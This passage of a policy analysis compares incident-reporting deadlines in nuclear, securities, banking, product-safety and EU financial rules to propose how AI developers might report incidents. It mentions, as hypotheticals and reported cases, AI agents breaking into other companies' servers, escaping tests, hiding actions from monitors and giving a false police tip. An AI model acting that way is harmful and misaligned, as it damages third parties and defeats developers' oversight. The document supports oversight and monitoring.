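A deadline that depends only on actual knowledge favours companies that monitor less. Suppose AI agents from two developers each break into a server on 1 May. Developer A has good monitors, learns of the break-in on 2 May and must report it by 5 May. Developer B has no monitors and learns of its break-in from a journalist on 1 August. B has saved the cost of monitoring, can comply fully by reporting on 4 August, and would have had no duty to report if it had never found out.

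How much this affects developers' behaviour is uncertain. They have other reasons to watch their agents, such as protecting their systems and keeping their customers, and few would switch off a monitor just to avoid sending a short form to Cal OES. They might be more willing to leave alerts unread, or to ask evaluators to report awkward findings only by telephone. Late detection is also common without bad faith, and a pure knowledge standard puts no limit on how long it can take. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

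A constructive knowledge standard removes B's advantage. If reasonable diligence would have revealed the break-in on 2 May, B's report was due on 5 May, the same day as A's. But B is then already 88 days late when the journalist calls, before it has had any chance to report, and filing would mean admitting a violation. If the maximum penalty for reporting 88 days late is the same as for never reporting, as it is in California, B may prefer to keep quiet and hope the journalist drops the story.

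Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by setting much lower fines for companies that report promptly after they actually learn of an incident. HIPAA penalties already depend partly on blame, since the definitions in the eCFR distinguish violations with "reasonable cause" from those involving willful neglect.

Reasonable diligence is also harder to define for an AI developer than for a hospital. Hospitals have long experience of guarding records, while agent monitoring is new and only a few companies do it at scale. If all of them do it badly, a court that compares B with its competitors may find B's effort reasonable. The federal guide of October 2026, which calls for tamper-resistant logs, could provide a better benchmark. Even a good monitor may miss an agent that hides its actions, in which case a constructive knowledge standard rightly gives the same discovery date as an actual knowledge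 standard.

Lawmakers can instead require monitoring directly. Under the GDPR, companies must have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB suggests tools that search logs for suspicious patterns. A regulator can penalise missing safeguards separately from a missing report. Under such a rule, B would have broken the law by not monitoring its agents, regardless of when its reporting period began. It's also much easier for an inspector to check whether logs exist than to establish what somebody knew in May.

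Record-keeping rules help uncover incidents only if they apply before an incident comes to light. CISA's proposed rule would make companies keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Those records would help investigators of known incidents, but B had reported nothing, so the rule would not have required it to keep any. A broader duty to log agents' actions would reduce users' privacy, because the logs would often contain their conversations and files. The EDPB notes that log data can itself be personal data.

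For alerts that a company did receive, a fixed review period would be simpler than arguing about diligence. A law could count an incident as discovered when any employee or contractor knows of it, or a set time after a severe alert, whichever comes first. With t_a as the time of the alert and R as the review period, that gives:

t_d = min(t_k, t_a + R)

If R were two days, the unread alert of 1 May would start the clock on 3 May, and the report would be due on 6 May. The developer would know this date in advance, which it can't under HIPAA's test. A developer could still get around the rule by making its monitor less sensitive or labelling fewer alerts as severe. The regulator would therefore have to specify some actions that a monitor must flag as severe, perhaps starting with any unauthorised login to another company's system.

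## Nuclear rules that allow time to judge significance

US nuclear plants have to meet several reporting deadlines, from 15 minutes for an armed attack to 60 days for a written account of an equipment failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sets each deadline according to how it would use the report. It may need to alert other agencies within minutes of an attack, but it can do little about a suspect weld until engineers determine whether the weld matters. A rule known as Part 21 gives companies a fixed period to evaluate a problem with a suspect part before they report it, much like the limited evaluation period described in the first section.

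### Telephone calls within one, four or eight hours

Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations requires plants to telephone the agency about urgent events. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, an NRC training text, says the calls are needed because the agency may have to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate information when the public is already worried.

A plant must report an emergency within an hour of declaring it, notifying state or local agencies first and then the NRC. Plants sort emergencies into four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency".

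This is a determination rule, so a plant could in theory delay the call by delaying the declaration. A separate rule, in Appendix E to Part 50, largely prevents this by requiring plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of their instruments showing that conditions have crossed a set threshold. If the reading appears at 2 p.m., the plant should declare by 2.15 and call the NRC by 3.15. The 15 minutes start when the reading is available to the operators, whether or not they have looked at it.

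If a plant discovers afterwards that it went through an emergency without declaring one, the NRC accepts a call within an hour of the discovery.

Other urgent events have deadlines of one, four or eight hours. Travers (2000), then the NRC's executive director for operations, explained in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* how the agency chose between four and eight. The four-hour group includes a sudden shutdown of a running reactor and a discharge of emergency cooling water into the reactor. After such an event, the NRC may want to activate part of its response plan and follow what happens. The eight-hour group includes a seriously degraded safety barrier and a fault that could have stopped a vital safety system from working. After these, the NRC might need to start a special inspection within about a day.

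Plants also have four hours to report a safety-related event for which they plan a news release. The event may be minor, but the NRC will have to answer questions about it.

These deadlines run from when the event occurs, or from its discovery if the event is already over. If a reactor shuts down at 2 a.m., the plant must call by 6 a.m. If engineers learn at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that a backup pump could not have worked for part of the previous week, the plant has until 6 p.m. that day. Counting from the occurrence is reasonable for a shutdown because operators in the control room see it happen, but it would be harsh on an AI developer, whose agent can spend weeks in someone else's network before anyone notices.

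Staff often don't know within a few hours whether an event meets the criteria. According to the NRC manual, the people on shift will generally report it anyway. If a later engineering review finds that the event wasn't reportable, staff call again to withdraw the report and explain why, which they can do at any time. Most of the careful judgement therefore happens after the first notice, which may take only a few minutes by telephone.

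### When the 60 days for a written report begin

Many of the same events also require a written report under section 50.73, due within 60 days of discovery. The NRC uses these reports to study unusual failures and trends across plants. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the plant to describe the sequence of events, the cause of each failure if known, the consequences for safety, and what it will do to prevent a repeat.

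The plant must also give the dates and approximate times of what happened and explain how it discovered each failure, which California and New York don't ask of AI developers.

NUREG-1022, the NRC's guidance on both sections, generally defines the discovery date as the day someone first found the problem, even if the evaluation finished much later. If a technician sees a fault and a supervisor doesn't review it for several days, the 60 days run from the technician's observation.

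In a hypothetical case, a technician finds a cracked bracket on a cooling pump on 4 March. Her supervisor looks at it on 8 March, and on 25 March engineers conclude that the pump would probably have failed in an earthquake. The written report is due on 3 May, 60 days after the technician found the crack. The evaluation took three weeks, leaving the plant 39 days to complete the report.

One sentence of guidance like this could settle whose knowledge counts under the New York and Illinois laws by starting the deadline when any engineer reads the log showing the problem.

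The shorter telephone deadlines are harder to apply to the cracked bracket, because nobody knew on 4 March that the pump could have failed. NUREG-1022 allows for the time a plant may need to evaluate whether a newly found condition is reportable. It sets no fixed number of days, but says the evaluation should move at a pace that matches the safety significance of the issue. The plant should also stop waiting for a final answer once it no longer reasonably expects that the equipment would work.

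A possible fault in the main emergency cooling system calls for an evaluation that day, while engineers might take weeks to evaluate a small departure from a design drawing. This is more flexible than a fixed evaluation period, but the company must have a rough idea of how significant a problem is before evaluating it. Nuclear engineers usually do, because plants have already analysed what each safety system is for and what happens if it fails. AI developers often have no comparable analysis.

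The written reports generally cover only events discovered within three years of occurring. Part 53, a set of rules for commercial reactors that the NRC finalized in March 2026, has the same limit for non-emergency telephone reports, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

### Attacks, thefts and leaked secrets

Section 73.1200 sets separate deadlines for physical security. Under the shortest, a plant must give notice within 15 minutes of beginning its security response to an actual or imminent attack, or of being warned by officials of one expected within 12 hours. The notice can be very brief. eCFR's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023) lists the name of the facility, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over. The plant may call the police before giving notice.

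The other deadlines run from discovery:

- One hour if there is "reason to believe" that someone has stolen nuclear material, or has tried or threatened to steal it.
- Four hours for an intruder in a protected area, an attempt to get in, or a newly found weakness that could defeat the plant's defence plan.
- Eight hours for a fault in a security system that could let someone in undetected, if the plant has not put a substitute in place in the required time.

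The one-hour rule combines a short deadline with a low standard of proof. The company doesn't need to confirm the theft or find the missing material before reporting. Attempts and threats count too, so the rule covers what AI researchers would call near misses. The NRC can handle these reports because few people try to steal plutonium. An AI developer probably sees attempts to break into its network every day, and a rule covering all of them would produce a huge number of reports.

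The eight-hour rule gives a plant a reason to respond to faults quickly. If an alarm fails and the plant posts a guard in time, it doesn't have to report the fault under that provision. A similar rule for AI could excuse a developer from reporting a broken monitor if it noticed the fault and promptly assigned people to do the monitoring instead. The developer would still have to report anything an agent did while the monitor was down.

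Under section 95.57, reproduced in NRC's *Reports*, companies must report a suspected theft of classified information within an hour of the *event*, rather than its discovery, with written confirmation within 30 days. Read literally, this means that if someone copies secret files at midnight and the company notices at 8 a.m., the report is already seven hours late. A regulator would presumably be lenient, but an AI law shouldn't depend on leniency when its drafters could just as easily start the deadline at discovery.

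Less serious lapses go into a log, and the company sends the NRC a copy every month. Small AI incidents and near misses could go into a similar log.

Some of these security deadlines may change, because in June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with performance-based ones. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

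### Part 21 and the time to judge a defect

Part 21 covers safety-related parts and services, and it binds suppliers as well as plants. It defines a deviation as a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, such as a valve made from the wrong grade of steel. A deviation counts as a defect only if it could create a substantial safety hazard. Suppliers find many deviations that aren't defects, so the rule gives them time to evaluate each one.

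The process has four steps.

1. The company discovers the deviation. In Part 21, this means that it completes the document which first identifies a deviation that might involve a substantial safety hazard.
2. It evaluates the deviation as soon as practicable, and in any case within 60 days of discovery. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the deviation and stating when the evaluation will be complete.
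3. If the evaluation finds a defect, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days.
4. The NRC must get a first notice within two days of the officer's receiving the information, and a written report within 30 days of that same moment.

Write t_i for the moment when the officer is informed. The limits are then:

t_s ≤ t_d + 60 days

t_i ≤ t_s + 5 working days

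t_r ≤ t_i + 2 days

Suppose a supplier completes its document on 4 March 2027 and takes all the time allowed at each step, and that no public holiday interrupts the five working days.

| Step | Latest date | Days after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the deviation | Thursday 4 March 2027 | 0 |
| Evaluation complete, or interim report filed | Monday 3 May | 60 |
| Responsible officer informed | Monday 10 May | 67 |
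| First notice to the NRC | Wednesday 12 May | 69 |
| Written report | Wednesday 9 June | 97 |

The NRC could therefore first hear of a confirmed defect 69 days after its discovery. That is more than four times California's 15 days, even though the NRC has a reputation for strictness.

Because of the interim report, a company can't postpone its first contact with the regulator by leaving its evaluation open. A supplier that finishes its evaluation on 3 May and finds a defect can wait until 12 May to tell the NRC, but a supplier that is still unsure on 3 May must write that day.

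However, Part 21 lets the company set its own end date for the evaluation after an interim report. If the supplier promises a result by Monday 2 August and keeps to that date, notice of a confirmed defect could come as late as 11 August, 160 days after discovery. By then, the NRC would have known of the possible problem for more than three months and could have pressed the supplier to hurry. This arrangement is reasonable as long as NRC staff read the interim reports.

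Part 21's definition of discovery has a weakness: the 60 days don't start until the company finishes a document. If an engineer notices the wrong steel on 22 February and her department doesn't complete the form until 4 March, those ten days don't count. Under NUREG-1022, the engineer's observation would have started the deadline for a plant's written report. The Part 21 date is easier to prove, because it is on the document, but also easier to delay. For AI incidents, the NUREG-1022 approach looks better if developers keep time-stamped records of who opened which alert.

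Informing a responsible officer moves the news from the engineering department to someone with authority to act. An officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can also face a civil penalty personally, whereas under the state AI laws the developer pays the fines for late reports.

A supplier that can't judge a deviation because it doesn't know how its customers use the part must tell them within five working days of realising this, so that they can do the evaluation. A similar case in AI would be a company that sells monitoring software to several developers and finds that the software misses one type of file transfer. Only the developers would know whether their agents could have used that type of transfer to copy something dangerous.

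Plants that report a defect under sections 50.72, 50.73 or 73.1200 don't have to repeat the process under Part 21. The long timeline therefore matters mostly for faulty parts that have not yet caused an event at a plant.

| Rule | What the company reports | When the time starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.72 | Declared emergency | Declaration | 1 hour |
| 50.72 | Sudden shutdown of a running reactor | Occurrence, or discovery if the event is over | 4 hours |
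| 50.72 | Seriously degraded safety barrier | Occurrence, or discovery if the event is over | 8 hours |
| 50.73 | Written account of an event | Discovery | 60 days |
| 73.1200 | Actual or imminent attack | Start of the security response | 15 minutes |
| 73.1200 | Theft of nuclear material, attempted or threatened theft | Discovery | 1 hour |
| 95.57 | Suspected theft of classified information | The event itself | 1 hour |
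| Part 21 | Defect in a part or service | Discovery | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to inform an officer, then 2 days for first notice |

### Why the NRC lengthened its deadlines

In February 1980, eleven months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring plants to report 12 types of significant event within one hour. According to its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, experience led the agency to amend the rule in 1983, 1992 and 2000. The NRC separated emergencies from other events, dropped several categories, and divided the remaining non-emergency events into groups with different deadlines.

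The 2000 amendments made the largest changes to timing. The NRC extended the deadline for reporting a discharge of emergency cooling water, or a shutdown required by a plant's operating rules, from one hour to four. It extended the deadline for most other activations of safety systems from four hours to eight, and the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. The NRC wanted each deadline to reflect how soon it needed the information in order to act.

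NRC staff had first proposed going further, by allowing eight hours to report nearly every event that was not an emergency. Most of the 27 letters they received supported this, but all except one came from plant operators and their organizations. The other came from a state agency, which worried about waiting eight hours to hear of certain events. The NRC reconsidered its own needs and kept a four-hour deadline for some events. It evidently gave a single objection from a government body that might have to respond to an accident more weight than a count of the letters would suggest.

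The NRC also wanted fewer reports about events with little bearing on safety, so it stopped requiring plants to report every condition outside their original design assumptions. It expected the total number of reports to fall, which would mostly reduce the burden on plants. Travers did not expect the agency itself to save meaningful resources.

The NRC's attempt to write a replacement shows how hard it is to define significance. The draft covered parts whose performance was "significantly degraded", if the same problem might affect similar parts. Operators objected that they would have to screen every failure of a single part, and that people would interpret the phrase in widely different ways. The NRC changed the test to whether one cause *could have prevented* two or more systems from doing their safety job, partly because plants had used similar wording for years. It also replaced a general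 reference to safety features with a list of named systems.

If nuclear engineers couldn't agree on what "significantly degraded" meant after 17 years under the same basic rules, AI developers are unlikely to agree on "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase in California's law. A list of specific safeguards would be easier to apply. An AI regulator could list, for example, the monitor that watches an agent and the barrier that keeps a test off the internet, and require a report whenever an agent gets past any listed safeguard.

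### Reporting rules under review since 2018

In August 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to abolish all telephone reports for non-emergency events. The Commission agreed in 2021 to consider changes, on two conditions. The staff could not shift the work of gathering and reporting facts onto the NRC's resident inspectors, and they had to stop work on the changes if these would unacceptably reduce the agency's awareness of events at the plants.

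In *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, Furstenau (2024) asked the Commission to publish a proposal that would remove some of the reports. The NRC analysis for that proposal estimated that removing six requirements would have a net benefit of about $8.1 million in 2023 dollars, or $3.7 million after discounting future savings at 7% a year. These sums are small for an entire industry over many years, which suggests that brief telephone reports cost little even when they are not very useful. This gives some support to lawmakers who would rather receive too many first notices from AI developers than too few.

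The NRC then eased enforcement before changing the rule. In February, the acting head of enforcement announced in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations* (Pham, 2026) that the agency would not cite plants for missing five of the telephone reports. In 2000, the NRC had decided that it needed two of these five within four hours: reports on discharges of emergency cooling water and reports on events with a planned news release.

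According to the memorandum, removing certain reports would save money without harming safety. It also cites executive actions that tell agencies to reduce burdens on energy producers, so its case isn't purely a technical judgement that the reports were worthless. The 60-day written reports would still include some of the information, such as accounts of safety systems that started or could have failed.

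The leniency was to last until 23 November 2026 at the latest, and a permanent change is due only in 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a broad September proposal that would update the rules for reporting non-emergency events and defects, so the Part 21 periods could also change. The NRC expects to publish the final version on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Unless the NRC extended the memorandum, plants therefore face about four months in which it could again penalise them for omitting reports under requirements it plans to reconsider.

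### How well the nuclear rules fit AI

The best argument for copying nuclear rules is the scale of the possible harm. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as "security-critical" sectors, in which the worst accidents could kill thousands within months. For nuclear power, he cites a 1975 study for the NRC that estimated 3,000 early deaths in the worst case. For AI, he points to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on power grids and systems that escape human control. He concludes that the older sectors' reporting rules are promising templates, and proposes that AI developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident.

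Ortega acknowledged in March 2025 that AI systems did not yet pose such threats. His argument depends on rapid progress, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make at least the cyber part easier to believe. But a similar death toll shows only that AI needs some serious reporting rule, not how many hours a company needs to recognise a dangerous incident or what a government could do with earlier notice.

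AI differs greatly from nuclear power on both points. A plant operator knows the normal levels of pressure, temperature and radiation, and the emergency classes specify in advance which readings require a declaration. In an emergency, a data link sends many of the readings straight to the NRC. AI developers have no agreed set of readings to watch or send.

The NRC also has decades of guidance and past reports to draw on when a plant is unsure. Its inspectors work at the plants every day, so it is harder for an operator to withhold bad news. An operator that misleads the agency puts its licence at risk. No US law currently requires a frontier developer to have a licence to train or release a model. If a developer called New York's new AI office at midnight about an escaped agent, it is unclear who would answer or what that person could do.

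The nuclear rules reserve their shortest deadlines for events that somebody can respond to at once. This suggests that a one-hour deadline for AI incidents would achieve little until some agency has staff on duty and the power to act. Short deadlines could still be of some use before then, because a state office can pass a warning to the police or to other developers.

Ortega proposes a substitute for the missing plant states. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose the developer claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a power company, and a customer's logs later show that it did. The developer would have to report the incident within 24 hours, even if the attack did no damage.

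An advantage of this proposal is that most of the argument about significance happens before the incident, when nobody is under pressure. But a developer could write vague claims that almost no event would weaken, so someone independent would have to review them. Many trivial events might also weaken a claim slightly, which would bring back the problem of too many reports. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models, so it would miss incidents during testing and internal use, though he notes that developers could write such documents before release too.

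The nuclear exemption for tests is worth copying more directly. A plant doesn't have to make the usual telephone report when a safety system starts as part of a pre-planned sequence during testing. If the system starts unexpectedly during a test, the plant still has to report it. Similar wording in the AI Kill Switch Act would make clear that its exclusion for structured testing doesn't cover an agent that leaves its test.

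Part 21's 60 days would be far too long for an agent loose in a hospital's network. They are better suited to a flaw that has not yet led to an incident. The company that sells faulty monitoring software might need several weeks to work out which transfers the software missed and whether any customers were exposed. But 60 days is still a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models every few months. A shorter version could allow 14 days to evaluate the flaw and two more to report it, with an interim notice on day 14 if the evaluation was unfinished.

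## How finance, product safety and cybersecurity rules time the judgement

A US public company must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to them. A company that sells heaters may normally investigate a suspected fault for up to ten working days, and then has 24 hours to report it. EU rules for financial firms and essential services use limits of 24 hours or less. These rules, like Part 21 for nuclear suppliers, have to allow for the time a company needs to judge how serious an incident is, and each can fail in a different way.

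The rule for public companies comes with an official list of stalling tactics, which is worth copying into AI laws. Its deadline is a worse model, because the rule exists to inform investors, and a government that may have to respond to an emergency needs to hear about an incident much sooner.

### Four business days after the company decides

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule requiring public companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is "material". Whether an incident is material depends on how a reasonable investor would view its impact. Companies report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. The rule doesn't cover AI developers that don't have to file reports with the SEC.

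This is a significance-gated clock with no fixed limit on the judgement:

t_r ≤ t_s + 4 business days

Suppose a company discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied its customer database. If it decides on 10 March that the theft is material, it must file by 16 March, but if it doesn't decide that until 10 June, the deadline is 16 June.

The SEC defended this design in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023). Most companies can't judge materiality on the day they discover an incident, so they gather facts until they can. By then they should have the information they need to file, because the form asks mainly about the incident's effect on the company, not technical details. The SEC expected few companies to have to file within a week of discovery.

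Some companies wanted to delay disclosing an attack until they had contained it. The SEC refused, citing evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced and lets attackers and employees profit by trading before the news is public. It also rejected a fixed financial threshold, because a theft of data might cost a company little and still ruin its reputation. Companies must therefore consider harm to customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits as well as financial losses.

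If a company doesn't yet know the full impact on day four, it says so in the filing, then amends the filing within four business days of getting the missing information. The SEC therefore accepts incomplete reports, but only after the company has decided that the incident is material.

### What counts as stalling

A determination rule usually lets a company avoid filing by never deciding whether an incident is material. To prevent this, the SEC requires companies to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident", as quoted in Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies objected that they might have to reach conclusions on too little information.

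"Unreasonable" could mean almost anything, but the SEC gave examples. A company delays unreasonably if it:

- postpones a board committee's meeting on the incident beyond the time it normally takes to convene;
- extends its own deadlines for assessing severity in order to delay disclosing an ongoing event;
- changes the criteria for telling senior management about an incident, for the same purpose.

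A company also can't wait for complete information if it already knows enough to judge whether an incident is material. It may be able to make that judgement while the investigation continues if intruders have reached its most valuable systems or taken large amounts of particularly important data.

These examples would transfer easily to AI. A developer's safety committee might put off a meeting about an escaped agent, or its lawyers might rewrite the severity scale the week after the escape. An investigator could find evidence of either in calendars and old documents, without having to prove what anyone believed.

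The SEC also accepts that a company shows good faith by following its normal internal practices. This protects honest companies, but it gives a company that wants to delay reporting a reason to adopt slow procedures before an incident occurs. If its policy gives the committee 30 days to meet, a 30-day wait looks normal. An AI law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to include their assessment deadlines in the safety frameworks they already publish, so that regulators could object to slow ones in advance.

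A company must decide whether a cyberattack was material even after the attack has ended, such as when it has paid a ransom and the criminals have returned its data, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Additional Guidance on Form*. Likewise, an AI developer shouldn't be able to avoid reporting an incident by shutting down the agent before the developer has finished its assessment.

Companies might also try to split one large incident into many small ones. The SEC proposed that companies add up their immaterial incidents and disclose them once the total became material. It dropped the proposal after many objected that companies had too many events to track. But its definition of an incident includes a series of related events, such as repeated small attacks by one intruder or attacks by different people through the same weakness.

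AI laws will need a similar provision. If a flaw in one model leads its agents to break into 400 small firms, causing $3 million of damage at each, the total is $1.2 billion. That is above California's $1 billion threshold, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and a developer could argue that each break-in was a separate incident.

The SEC has punished a company for judging an incident too slowly, though under a different rule. Stock exchanges must notify the SEC immediately of a computer intrusion unless they can immediately estimate that the effect is minor. In 2021, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, took four days to conclude that an intrusion was minor, and did not notify the SEC while it was deciding. The company and its affiliates agreed in May 2024 to pay $10 million, even though the intrusion had little effect.

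A late Item 1.05 filing has milder consequences in some respects. The company can still use a shorter form to sell new shares, and it has limited protection from some fraud claims over the delay. The SEC considered losing the shorter form too severe a consequence for a company dealing with an attack, and it generally offers the protection from fraud claims where managers must judge materiality quickly.

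### Companies that filed before deciding

Companies soon made the opposite mistake, filing under Item 1.05, which is meant for material incidents, before they had determined that an incident was material. In *SEC Issues New Statement on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*, Kajunski, Bruno and colleagues describe an initial "flurry" of voluntary filings. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*, one company reported that an incident had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer.

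Companies that file before deciding anything probably do so to avoid being accused of delay. But Data Protection Report's *SEC final rule on reporting material cybersecurity incidents* warns that such a filing may confuse investors about how serious the incident is and lead the SEC to ask questions.

Erik Gerding, then the director of the SEC's corporation finance division, responded on 21 May 2024 in a statement reproduced in Columbia Law School's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024). He didn't want to discourage early disclosure, but he encouraged companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material and to use another part of the form, such as the optional Item 8.01, for everything else. Otherwise investors might mistake minor incidents for major ones, or the reverse.

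A company that files under Item 8.01 must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. If it finds that it is, it must file under Item 1.05 within four business days. Gerding added that some incidents are so significant that a company can call them material before it knows their impact. His statement, like all staff statements, had no legal force.

Companies seem to have followed the advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 26 (63%) used the optional Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. The count begins a month before Gerding's statement and has no earlier period for comparison, so it can't show how much the statement changed companies' choices. It also leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed, and it doesn't separate Item 8.01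 filings by companies that had found the incident immaterial from those by companies that had not finished deciding.

Premature filings do more harm in a public system than in a confidential one. A false alarm on Form 8-K can move a share price, whereas one sent privately to Cal OES mostly takes up an official's time. The SEC contrasted Item 1.05 with CIRCIA, whose confidential reports are meant to help the government respond to attacks. It also assured companies that they could alert other firms and government bodies immediately after discovering an incident, and that doing so would not necessarily mean they had judged it material.

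Public disclosure rules also need an exception for cases where publishing would be dangerous, which rules for private reports to a government mostly don't need. The Attorney General can delay an Item 1.05 filing by up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify up to another 60 days. A filing due on 16 March could therefore wait until 14 July, and the SEC can allow further delay after that.

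### The campaign against Item 1.05

Item 1.05 appears unchanged as of late November 2026, but it may not last. In December 2025, Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) noted that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had signalled doubts about whether the rule was useful or necessary. The law firm thought SEC staff would probably pay the rule less attention, revise it, or both.

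The SEC then asked for comments on its cybersecurity disclosure rules in January 2026. Five trade associations asked it in April to rescind Item 1.05 and return to a general principle of disclosing whatever is material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). If the SEC keeps the rule, they want explicit legal protection for what companies disclose. They also request equivalent changes for foreign companies that file with the SEC in their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

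The SEC planned to propose broad changes to company disclosures in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*. On 23 November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) said an apparent line-by-line review of the SEC's non-financial disclosure rules was still under way, but did not mention Item 1.05. If the SEC rescinds Item 1.05, companies will no longer have to meet the four-day deadline but will still have general duties not to mislead investors.

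### Thirty-six hours for banks

US banks have a much shorter deadline under the Computer-Security Incident Notification Rule, which three federal banking regulators have applied since 2022. A bank must notify its regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. A notification incident is a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted the bank's business or is reasonably likely to do so.

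The regulators first proposed to count the deadline from the bank's good-faith belief that such an incident had occurred. They changed the start event to a determination after banks asked for a clearer standard. A bank knows exactly when it made a determination, but a regulator can't easily show that the bank should have made it sooner. New York's AI law contains both kinds of start event.

If a bank discovers an intrusion at 9 a.m. on Monday and determines at 3 p.m. on Wednesday that its payment service is likely to fail, the notice is due at 3 a.m. on Friday. If it had made the determination at noon on Monday, the notice would have been due by the end of Tuesday. The 36 hours start when the bank makes its determination, so the deadline depends on how long the bank takes to assess the intrusion.

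The short deadline is workable because the notice requires so little. A bank can telephone or send an email, and the rule prescribes no form. The regulator can then ask whether other banks use the same failed supplier. In their April letter, the trade associations asked the SEC to align its definition of an incident with the bank rule's, which depends on actual impact. Banks evidently find that definition easier to work with. It would suit AI near misses poorly because it requires some harm to a system or its data to have already occurred.

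### Ten working days to investigate a product

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) limits how long companies can investigate a possible defect. A manufacturer, importer or retailer must report immediately, which the CPSC interprets as within 24 hours, once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. If the company isn't sure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. It can take longer only if it can show that the extra time is reasonable.

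At the end of the ten days, the CPSC treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed. This resembles HIPAA's test of reasonable diligence, but the company knows in advance when the CPSC will apply it. In the symbols used earlier, the usual limit for a reportable hazard is:

t_r ≤ min(t_s, t_d + 10 working days) + 24 hours

Suppose a company receives a complaint on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its heaters has scorched a wall. If a test on Thursday 4 March finds a loose wire that could start fires, the company must report by Friday 5 March. If its engineers are still undecided on Monday 15 March, and a competent test would have found the loose wire by then, the report is due on Tuesday 16 March.

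The CPSC also ordinarily allows a company at most five working days for information to get from the employee who receives it to someone responsible for reporting. AI laws could set a similar limit for cases such as a support worker opening a victim's email, but five working days would be too long for an ongoing attack.

A company can still abuse the system by treating each complaint as new and inconclusive. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, began receiving reports in late 2018 that people and objects were being pulled under one of its treadmills. By the time it reported to the CPSC in March 2021, it had more than 150 such reports, including one of a child's death. In January 2023, Peloton agreed to a civil penalty of about $19 million for reporting late and for distributing recalled treadmills. A ten-day limit on investigations doesn't guarantee prompt reporting, but it makes a two-year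 delay very hard to defend.

The CPSC's rule is the closest of these to the capped deadline described in the first section. Its ten working days, like Part 21's longer evaluation period, suit a dormant flaw better than an AI agent that has escaped control.

### Four hours and 24 hours for EU financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm to send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification to send the notification.

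For an incident that the firm classifies within the first 24 hours, the deadline is:

t_r ≤ min(t_s + 4 hours, t_d + 24 hours)

For one that it classifies later, the deadline is:

t_r ≤ t_s + 4 hours

A bank that becomes aware of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday could face any of these due times:

| When the bank classifies the incident as major | Hours after awareness | First notification due |
|---|---|---|
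| Monday, 3 p.m. | 6 | Monday, 7 p.m. (hour 10) |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | 23 | Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 25 | Tuesday, 2 p.m. (hour 29) |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | 54 | Wednesday, 7 p.m. (hour 58) |

If the bank classifies the incident as major at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, it has only an hour to notify the authorities. Waiting until 10 a.m. to classify it would move the deadline five hours later. That delay hardly matters. The larger gap is that a bank that never classifies the incident as major never has to report it, so the 24-hour limit is not a real outer limit. A rule with a real outer limit would require a short notice at hour 24 for any incident that the firm had neither classified nor cleared.

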